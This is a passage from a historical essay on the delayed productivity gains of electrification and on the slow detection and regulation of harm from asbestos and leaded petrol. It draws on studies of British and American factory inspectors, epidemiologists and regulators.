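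Capital followed the same pattern. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but it fell in 15 of them during the 1920s. Output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that had electrified more. This correlation is better evidence of electricity's role than the yeast result, which suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it.

The productivity surge came about forty years after Edison's first power station opened and insurers first counted electrical fires. The country as a whole had good evidence of the acute harms decades before it had a visible productivity gain. Buyers of electric light, however, had benefited since 1880, so they experienced no such delay. Output figures also leave out some of their gains. David argues that in its early years a general-purpose technology is often used to improve goods and services in ways the statistics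 do not measure.

### Other causes, and Britain

David and Wright credit other causes as well as electricity. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration, and new laws then largely ended it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to general prices, than it had ten years before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Cheap power from the new regional utilities and high investment in the 1920s also encouraged firms to build new plants, which gave them the chance to install unit drive.

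David and Wright found that output per worker and output per machine rose together across industries. If higher labour costs alone had raised output per worker, by leading firms to replace workers with machines, output per machine would have tended to fall where output per worker rose most. David and Wright conclude that higher labour costs and electrification reinforced each other, partly because a fast, connected production line needed reliable workers who would stay.

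Britain is a rough test because its wages also jumped after the war. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. This timing is consistent with electricity raising productivity, but the gain was much smaller than the American one. David and Wright suggest that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain let apprenticeships decline without replacing them.

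Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost from electrification. They found at most a moderate link between electricity and output per worker across 108 British industries in the early 1930s. They also reject David and Wright's view that British factories had caught up in their use of electricity by the late 1930s. By their measure, the other four countries in the mid-1930s used about as much electricity per worker as the United States had in 1920.

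That last finding weakens their case somewhat. The American surge was only beginning in 1920, so by their own figures a comparable surge elsewhere would not have been expected until shortly before the Second World War. Even so, electrification evidently did not guarantee a surge as large as the American one or on the same schedule.

The American case is also in doubt. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated productivity for 38 sectors between 1899 and 1941, with a better allowance for workers' education. They estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3 per cent a year, compared with an older estimate of 1.7. They too found that growth was spread widely across sectors, but they rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity drove it and credited an American system in which efficient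 firms readily displaced inefficient ones.

The two explanations overlap, since a firm with a new electrified plant could more easily displace a competitor with an old one. The dispute affects estimates of how much electricity contributed more than estimates of how late the contribution came. Bakker and colleagues estimate that a group of "great inventions" that includes electricity added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1899–1909 and just over 0.8 points in 1929–41. If they are right, the largest national gain came even later than the 1920s.

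## Asbestos

The use of asbestos spread with steam and electricity. Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and that mills can spin into yarn and weave into cloth. Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection.

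Buyers of asbestos benefited at once. A boiler wrapped in it lost less heat and burned less coal. Electrical firms covered cables with asbestos, shipbuilders lined bulkheads with it, and builders used cheap asbestos-cement sheets and tiles. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. Manufacturers also did well. Turner Brothers of Rochdale, Lancashire, earned almost £9 million in 1965, its best year.

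### Warnings from inspectors

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Under a microscope, its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. She explained that the harm was easy to miss because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and only comparative death statistics can show how many of their workmates died. Inspectors had no time to collect those statistics.

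A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory, where machines comb out the fibres. The man said that ten people had worked there when he started and that the others had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely because factories took more care over dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills.

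The British Factory Department surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910–11 and found no serious hazard, but it examined only 40 workers, according to *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971). Animal experiments showed mild lung scarring, and inspectors pressed factories to install extractor fans. But inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action, and the department never published the 1917 results.

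Bartrip (1998) argues in *Too little, too late* that hindsight makes these early warnings seem more prominent than they were. The inspectors' 1899 report gave asbestos fewer than six lines in 536 pages. As late as 1929, a chest specialist could find no mention of asbestos in the standard works on lung disease. This explains well why officials paid little attention, but it is a weaker defence of the 1906 inquiry, which had heard a specific claim about nine deaths in one room and could have tried to test it.

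### Insurers act on suspicion

By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. Insurers could act without proof because wrongly turning someone away lost them only a premium, a smaller loss than the burden a mistaken government restriction would have put on the whole industry.

Insurers had made boilers and wiring safer, but they responded to asbestos by declining to cover the workers, so detecting the harm early protected only the insurers. Other insurers later forgot the danger, and Lloyd's of London nearly collapsed in the early 1990s under American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos.

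### Merewether and Price

In 1924 Nellie Kershaw, who had worked for Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died with badly scarred lungs. William Cooke, the pathologist who examined her, blamed asbestos and published the case, but Kershaw also had tuberculosis, so the cause was uncertain. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer of health told the Factory Department about an asbestos worker in a city hospital who had scarred lungs but no tuberculosis, and the department ordered a proper investigation.

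*Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) describes the results. Edward Merewether, a doctor, studied the workers, and Charles Price, an engineer, studied the dust. About 2,200 people in Britain worked with pure or nearly pure asbestos. Merewether examined 374 of them, X-rayed 133, and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs, such as mining, might have scarred their lungs. He deliberately chose many long-serving workers because they were rare. For comparison, the last column below shows how long people at several factories had worked in the industry.

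| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With scarred lungs | Share scarred (%) | Share of workforce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26 | 26 |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32 | 7 |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54 | 3 |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81 | 2 |

Of the 363 workers, 95 (26 per cent) had asbestosis, the scarring that asbestos causes. That figure is too high for the whole industry because the sample had too many long-serving workers. Multiplying the rate for each length of service by its share of the workforce gives about 12 per cent. But that is probably too low, since with one exception Merewether examined only people who were at work that day, and he heard of others who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints. Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for workers with 20 years' service, but the original table shows 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

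The evidence convincingly linked the disease to both length of service and dust. Spinners, who breathed less dust, fell ill later than people in dustier jobs. Merewether expected dust control to greatly reduce the disease within about ten years.

### The British rules

Once it had this evidence, the Factory Department negotiated with manufacturers and then with trade unions, and its regulations took effect on 1 March 1932. If wide use began around 1900, when the industry began expanding rapidly, the detection lag for asbestosis was about 30 years and the action lag was only two years.

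The rules had large gaps. Merewether had recommended getting dust below the level in spinning rooms, where many workers still fell ill after about 15 years. The committee of inspectors and manufacturers instead used the dust level of spinning under good conditions as its benchmark and required controls only in dustier processes. Officials refused union requests to cover spinning and to require extractor fans during ship refits, so the rules left out people who fitted or stripped asbestos on ships. The government prosecuted only two firms between 1931 and 1968.

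Bartrip defends the rules partly on the grounds that recorded asbestosis deaths in 1957 were twice the 1931 figure, while asbestos imports were more than seven times as high. That comparison overstates the rules' success, because people who died in 1957 had mostly inhaled the dust decades earlier, when imports were much lower. Better evidence comes from the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who found in the 1950s that disease was less common among men who had spent fewer years in the factories before 1933.

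### Cancer

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestosis patients in the 1930s. German researchers had linked the two by 1938, and Germany made the cancer a compensable industrial disease in 1943, but Britain did so only in the 1980s.

In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Doll to study deaths among its Rochdale workers. He followed 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Thirty-nine had died, compared with 15.4 expected from national death rates, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. The gap was so large that a study of only 113 men was enough to show the danger. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

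Some researchers remained unconvinced. Selikoff (1964) cited British records of 365 people who had died with asbestosis, 65 of whom also had cancer of the lung or its lining. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, used a trade union's records after a company refused him access to its own. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. These men installed asbestos products, so factory rules would not have protected them.

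Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was even more alarming. It is very rare in people who have not breathed asbestos, and it usually kills within a year. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases near asbestos mines and traced earlier exposure in all but two. Some patients had played on waste dumps as children. *Epidemiology of Mesothelial Tumors in the London Area* (Newhouse and Thompson, 1965) covered 76 patients. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

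A few months' exposure to asbestos seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused this cancer, so the harm took more than 60 years to detect.

### Why proof took so long

The harm from asbestos takes unusually long to appear. Lung cancer typically develops 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. Factories usually became less dusty in the meantime, so manufacturers could attribute new evidence of disease to old conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had reasoned this way in 1906. In October 1964, at the New York conference where Selikoff presented his results, other researchers suggested that the Rochdale factory might have eliminated its hazards completely. Nobody could confirm or refute this without waiting another 20 years.

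The industry was also small. A survey of 40 workers in 1910 could easily have included almost no one with ten years' service. Even in the late 1920s, only 17 of the 775 workers whose service Merewether tabulated had 20 years or more.

Staff turnover also hid the disease. The census counted 3,762 asbestos workers in 1921 and 4,286 in 1931. With so little growth, most of the 62 per cent who had served under five years must have replaced people who had left. Those who left because they were ill went to doctors who could easily mistake asbestosis for tuberculosis. Healthy workers stayed, and decades later some factory workers still pointed to the pensioners at the annual party as proof that the job was safe.

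Company secrecy added to these natural obstacles. By 1949 the industry had two unpublished American reports of excess lung tumours in mice. Turner Brothers' doctor looked for lung cancer in Rochdale three times and found no evidence, but he admitted he knew nothing about statistics.

### Peak use and peak disease

In the preferred model in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005), a man's yearly risk of dying from mesothelioma rises in proportion to the time since exposure raised to the power 2.6. The risk after 40 years is therefore about six times (2^2.6) the risk after 20. A man who breathed the dust at 25 faces most of his risk in old age, when his employer may have stopped using asbestos long ago.

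The model put Britain's peak exposure in 1967 and predicted that deaths would peak in 2013 at about 2,130 a year. Hodgson and colleagues inferred the exposure partly from the deaths, so the two dates are not independent, but the inferred pattern also roughly matched imports of blue and brown asbestos, the most dangerous types. The forecast was roughly right about the timing but too low. Mesothelioma deaths in Britain rose from 153 in 1968 to an average of 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). That average was above the top of the forecast's range, 2,450 a year. Deaths fell to 2,146 in 2024. Men born between 1935 and 1939, who started work as asbestos use was approaching its peak, have among the highest death rates at any given age.

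Because of this delay, yearly deaths from pleural mesothelioma in England and Wales rose by about 75 per cent between 1968 and 1978, while imports of blue asbestos were falling fast (Gardner, Acheson and Winter, 1982, *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales*).

### The case for controlled use

Many experts thought that governments should control asbestos rather than ban it. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, called a total ban "ludicrous" and argued that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Asbestos prevented fires, and car brakes relied on it. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector who had resigned when Britain would not ban lead paint, believed in 1931 that asbestos had no suitable substitute. Merewether also found that disease developed more slowly in workers exposed to less dust. The danger also varies by type,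 with brown asbestos causing roughly a hundred times the mesothelioma risk of white, according to *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in the British population*.

Factories can install fans to remove dust, but building sites generally can't. British carpenters were still cutting brown asbestos board with power tools in the 1980s. The Health and Safety Executive attributes 17 per cent of mesotheliomas in men born in the 1940s to carpentry. The fire-safety argument for asbestos also weakened as substitutes appeared. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had substitutes.

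### Bans

Sweden banned blue asbestos in 1973. Denmark banned asbestos in 1980, Italy in 1992, and France banned all types in 1997. Britain and the European Union adopted full bans in 1999, and the EU gave its member states until 2005 to comply. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost its final appeal in 2001. The appeal judges found that nobody had shown "controlled use" to be effective. More than 60 countries now have bans, according to *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)*.

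Many of these bans came after use had fallen. *Pleural cancer mortality in Spain* records that Spanish imports peaked between 1973 and 1977, but Spain did not ban asbestos until 2002. The United States is a more extreme case, with use falling from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 150 in 2023, according to Flanagan (2026) in *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned white asbestos, the only type still in use, in March 2024. Imports of the fibre stopped that May, but some chlorine plants are allowed to use asbestos until 2036, and one use in handling nuclear waste can continue until 2037.

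Industry groups have challenged the American rule as too strict, while unions and health campaigners want it tightened. The EPA told the court that it would not reopen the rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* that the judges seemed ready to side with the agency at a hearing on 1 June 2026 and questioned whether any of the challengers had the right to sue. The ban was still in place then.

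The world used about 930,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, down from 2 million in 2000. Much of it goes into cement pipes and roofing in Asia. The 2025 figure may be too low. The USGS's *Asbestos* (2025) estimated 1.1 to 1.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2024, and *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), from the campaign group IBAS, quotes newer data that put Russian output at its usual level.

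### Ignorance and inaction

Ignorance explains most of the delay before 1930, though officials could have shortened it by following up Murray's patient and Deane's advice about death statistics. From 1932 to 1964, ignorance was only part of the cause. Few people outside South Africa could have known about mesothelioma before 1960, but the government knew that asbestos dust scarred lungs, hardly enforced its own rules, and left asbestos installers unprotected.

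After 1964 the delay was mostly due to inaction. Britain's 1969 regulations set a dust limit that took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers exposed at that limit would get asbestosis. Tighter limits and licences for contractors came in the 1980s, after a television documentary about a dying woman who had worked in an asbestos factory for only a few months. The full ban came 35 years after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

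The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of them. Greenpeace is a campaign group, and some users would have struggled to find substitutes in 1965. But most uses had a substitute by the mid-1970s, and a ban then would probably still have prevented many of those cases.

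## Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol reached almost everyone who lived near a road, whereas asbestos mostly harmed people who worked with it or lived nearby. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. The title of Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quotes the first-century physician Dioscorides on the effects of lead. By 1914 American doctors had reported the death of a child who chewed lead paint off a crib. When General Motors (GM) began selling leaded petrol in February 1923, the open question was whether the small amounts of lead in exhaust could hurt anyone.

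### Engine knock

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from the same fuel. In an idealised engine, the share of heat that becomes work is 1 − *r*^(−0.4), where *r* is the compression ratio, the volume of the mixture before compression divided by its volume afterwards. Raising *r* from 4 to 6 increases that share from 43 to 51 per cent. Real engines waste far more heat but also gain from higher compression.

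Squeezing also heats the mixture. The flame should spread smoothly from the spark, but the unburnt mixture ahead of it ignites all at once if it gets too hot. Drivers hear this as a knock, typically when climbing a hill. Each knock heats the cylinder, which makes another more likely, and repeated knocking can damage the engine. So carmakers had to keep compression low.

At a U.S. Public Health Service meeting on leaded petrol, Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, described his team's search for a way to stop engine knock (*Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). Adding 3 per cent of iodine or 2 per cent of aniline, an industrial chemical, worked, but neither was available in large enough quantities. The team then worked through the elements and found that heavy ones tended to work best. In December 1921 they tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, and found that one part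 in 1,300 was enough, at a cost of one cent per gallon. In the hot cylinder it breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that cause knock.

The lead oxide fouled the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out with the exhaust and into the street.

Drivers benefited at once. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that the first three cars to finish the 1923 Indianapolis 500 ran on leaded petrol. The larger gain depended on new engines. Kettering said engineers could build cars that went at least 50 per cent further on a gallon, but GM had not yet redesigned its engines because drivers first had to be able to buy the fuel everywhere. The first customers used the new fuel in old engines, like the factory owners who attached an electric motor to their old line shafts. By the mid-1930s at least 70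 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

### The alcohol alternative

Alcohol also prevents knock. In October 1921 Thomas Midgley, the chemist who ran GM's search for an anti-knock additive, drove a high-compression car from Dayton, Ohio, to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol. He praised how cleanly it burned. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent knock. Kovarik (2005) calls this deceit in *Ethyl* and points to the money at stake. In 1923 Midgley had calculated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year.

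Midgley's claim was false, but alcohol was harder to supply than tetraethyl lead. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925. Adding 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead to every gallon would have taken less than 10 million gallons of it, while a 20 per cent alcohol blend would have taken 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol. Midgley had put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at $2 a gallon. Oil companies also sold petrol blended with benzol, a coal product, but benzol is poisonous too.

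Alcohol did work, however. In 1933 the US Navy tested a 20 per cent blend and found it almost exactly equal to leaded petrol. Without lead, drivers would still have had cars, though they would probably have paid more for fuel or put up with less efficient engines for some years.

### A warning before the first sale

On 11 October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service that leaded petrol was "a serious menace to the public health". He reported that early production had already caused several serious poisonings, and he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. According to *A 'Gift of God'?*, a 1985 history by Rosner and Markowitz based on government files, an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there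 was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to Pierre du Pont, whose family's chemical company, DuPont, partly owned GM. Midgley replied that the companies had given the matter "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive under a name that left out the word "lead". Ethyl obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication.

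### The deaths of 1924

Concentrated tetraethyl lead gives off a vapour, passes through the skin and attacks the brain. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men making it at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died and 35 others fell seriously ill. Victims became violent or snatched at insects that were not there. DuPont's workers called their plant, also in New Jersey, the "House of the Butterflies". Speakers at the 1925 conference put the number of deaths at all the plants at 11 to 15, while Kovarik's figures add up to 19.

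New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and New York's ban lasted more than three years. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests showed little danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a public health professor at Harvard, called the Bureau's report inadequate. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust build up.

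The deaths came less than two years after leaded petrol first went on sale, while drivers were still discovering its benefits. The men who died had handled the pure lead compound, so their deaths were weak evidence about the dangers of exhaust. But they made leaded petrol front-page news, and the Surgeon General called a conference.

### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the conference met in Washington for one day, on 20 May. (That date is from the official record; Needleman and Gee give 24 May.)

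Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that facts, not fears, should decide the matter. His side's best evidence came from Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, who reported on interviews with 170 men who had handled leaded petrol for an average of 11 months. Most had also handled the concentrated additive. Nine had been ill at some time, but Vaughan linked none of the illnesses to the petrol.

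Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, wrote to health officers in 13 cities. Eleven replied, and none knew of any illness caused by leaded petrol. Hayhurst argued that 27 months of public sales "should have sufficed" to reveal some poisonings, especially since some people are unusually sensitive to lead. He admitted that lead might accumulate too slowly to have shown its effects yet.

Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Rosner and Markowitz found a letter he wrote six days before the conference. In it he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

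Hayhurst's public argument assumed that doctors would notice the poisonings. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, replied that 999 doctors in 1,000 would miss mild poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, he said, ordinary doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. Hayhurst's argument also assumed that the harm would appear within 27 months. Asbestosis, which Merewether found only in workers with at least five years' service, would not have appeared that soon.

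Henderson estimated the dose from measurements of carbon monoxide in city streets. He calculated that an engine burning leaded petrol would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. A person breathing the air of a busy street for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram. One authority had estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's figure was an upper estimate, because he assumed that every car used leaded petrol and that no lead stayed in the exhaust system. Even so, it implied a small margin of safety.

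Others worried about scale. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country when even well-run factories had some lead poisoning. She urged chemists to look for a substitute, as British chemists had done midway through the First World War after a solvent used on aircraft killed 12 workers.

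Howard didn't want the companies to give up leaded petrol without proof that it was harmful, but Aub wanted proof that it was safe before they sold it again. A Pennsylvania official objected to Aub's position because doctors would have nobody to examine if nobody sold the fuel. Henderson answered that researchers could supply some garages for a trial without selling to the public. The trial would have produced evidence about adults at work, but probably not about children.

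In a speech on 21 April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had already predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. The conference endorsed Ethyl's temporary halt and asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to report by January if possible.

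### Seven months and 252 men

The experts had no time to follow people for years, so their investigators looked for men who had already used the fuel. They found them in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes five groups:

| Group | Men |
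|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in industries with a known lead hazard | 61 |

The investigators measured lead in the men's faeces, tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, and looked for stippling, the specks that lead can cause in red blood cells. The study was short, but it included a check on its method. The men in the last group were known to breathe lead, so if the tests could not detect it in them, a negative result in drivers would be uninformative.

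In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if regulations controlled its sale and use. It had found small amounts of lead stored in some men's bodies but no recognisable poisoning.

A simple calculation shows how little this result could rule out. If each man has a probability *p* of falling ill, the chance that none of *n* men falls ill is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

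Only 134 of the 252 men had been driving on leaded petrol or handling it, so the upper limit on the poisoning rate is 3/134, or 2.2 per cent, rather than the 1.2 per cent it would be for all 252. For the 57 garage and filling-station workers alone, it is about 5 per cent. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had told the conference that about 767,000 Americans drove for a living or worked in garages and filling stations. If each had a 1 per cent risk of poisoning, nearly 7,700 would have fallen ill, yet at that risk a study of 134 men would have found no cases about one time in four.

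The rule also covers only the effects the investigators looked for, in the people they examined, during the time they had. All the subjects were adult men, and few had used leaded petrol for much more than two years. Nobody examined children or tested anyone's intelligence. A study of 25,000 such men would have lowered the limit a great deal but would still have missed the main harm.

The committee knew its study was limited. It warned that wider use might create different conditions, and that longer experience might reveal poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for further research. One member, Charles-Edward Winslow, wanted to recommend a continued search for alternatives, but the final report left this out. Sales resumed, and Ethyl accepted a limit of 3 cubic centimetres a gallon. The government never carried out the follow-up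 research, and Ethyl paid for its own studies.

### How lead came to look natural

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, ran those studies. GM had hired him in 1924 after the poisonings at its Dayton plant. The industry later gave $130,000 to open a laboratory for him, and he became Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years, nearly all the data on leaded petrol came from industry-funded research.

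Kehoe's main argument depended on his choice of control groups. At the 1925 conference he reported finding lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol. Men who worked with the fuel had no more lead than these controls, so he thought the amounts unimportant. Aub replied that his laboratory found no lead in normal people. Howard Haggard of Yale thought Kehoe had accidentally shown that the whole city was exposed.

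Kehoe had already made this kind of mistake with animals. He put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs, left others untreated, and found about the same amount of lead in both. He had kept them all in a room where the company stored returned cans of the additive, and he admitted that dust there had spoiled the experiment. Contaminated controls shrink or erase the difference between exposed and unexposed subjects, so a harmful exposure can look harmless.

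To answer his critics, Kehoe tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry, and found lead in them too. The villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. He concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body, that people had adapted to it, and that it caused poisoning only above some high level. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive".

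Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. His method required him to detect tiny amounts of lead in rocks, but he kept finding much more than theory predicted because lead was getting in from his chemicals and the laboratory air. So he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where he and his colleagues wore gowns and masks. He then measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, in tuna from deep water, and in Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated.

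These samples gave Patterson the uncontaminated comparison that Kehoe lacked. They showed that modern people carried far more lead than their distant ancestors. Needleman's 1998 article puts the increase at 100 times, and his later chapter with Gee puts it at about 600 times. Even the lower figure undermined Kehoe's claim. In 1965 Patterson proposed calling modern levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels before human pollution. A typical level could still be harmful, and a few thousand years was too short for people to have evolved a tolerance.

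Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. He had measured how much lead people carried, but could not tell from those measurements how it affected them.

### Children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, who later wrote the histories of Kehoe and Patterson, supplied much of that evidence. He was a leading opponent of the lead industry, so his accounts of the two men are partisan, but the conference record confirms what he says about contaminated controls. From 1970 the federal government paid for independent research on children and lead, and Needleman used the money to collect milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years and can show earlier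 exposure after blood levels have fallen.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs. The difference was about 5 points, which the industry dismissed as small. It is small for one child, but across a population it changes how many people have very low or very high scores. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 and the same share above 130. If the average falls to 95, the share below 70 rises to 4.8 per cent and the share above 130 falls to 1 per cent.

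Needleman's study alone could not settle the cause, because he could not assign children to different levels of lead exposure, and families in polluted neighbourhoods differ in other ways that affect test scores. Later research found effects at lower and lower exposures. In the 1960s American health authorities considered a child's blood lead high at 60 micrograms per decilitre, and researchers have since found lower IQs in children with levels of 5 micrograms.

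### Catalytic converters

American regulators began removing lead before most of this evidence existed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and GM planned to meet them with catalytic converters, devices that use platinum to turn those gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that leaded petrol would have to be phased out. The new cars needed unleaded fuel, so leaded petrol lost its market as drivers replaced their old cars.

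Doctors at the Environmental Protection Agency also pressed for a separate limit on health grounds, because they feared that lead would return if engineers found a substitute for platinum. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in all petrol in stages. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe drafting the rule and stress the value of independent scientists' advice.

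The industry said removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule. It held that regulation under the Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent" harm, which was close to what Aub had asked for in 1925. A much stricter limit in 1986 removed nearly all the remaining lead, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

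Converters therefore explain much of the timing. Without them, the EPA would have had to defend its limit while carmakers still wanted the additive, and might have lost or taken much longer.

### Falling blood lead and lost IQ

The phase-out worked as an unplanned experiment. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the lead they put in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Between 1975 and 1984 lead use in petrol fell by 73 per cent and lead in the air by 71 per cent. Lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans, may also have declined, so petrol may not account for the whole fall in blood lead. Still, Kehoe had told the Senate that people could not escape absorbing lead, but within 15 years they were absorbing much less.

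McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ loss from lead exposure in the US. They used national surveys of blood lead, which began in 1976, and estimated young children's levels in earlier years from the amount of leaded petrol in use. They then converted each age group's blood lead into lost IQ points, using a curve from earlier studies of children, and multiplied by the number of people in the group.

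"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. It also estimated that Americans alive that year had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. The estimated loss was largest for people born between 1966 and 1970, at an average of 5.9 points.

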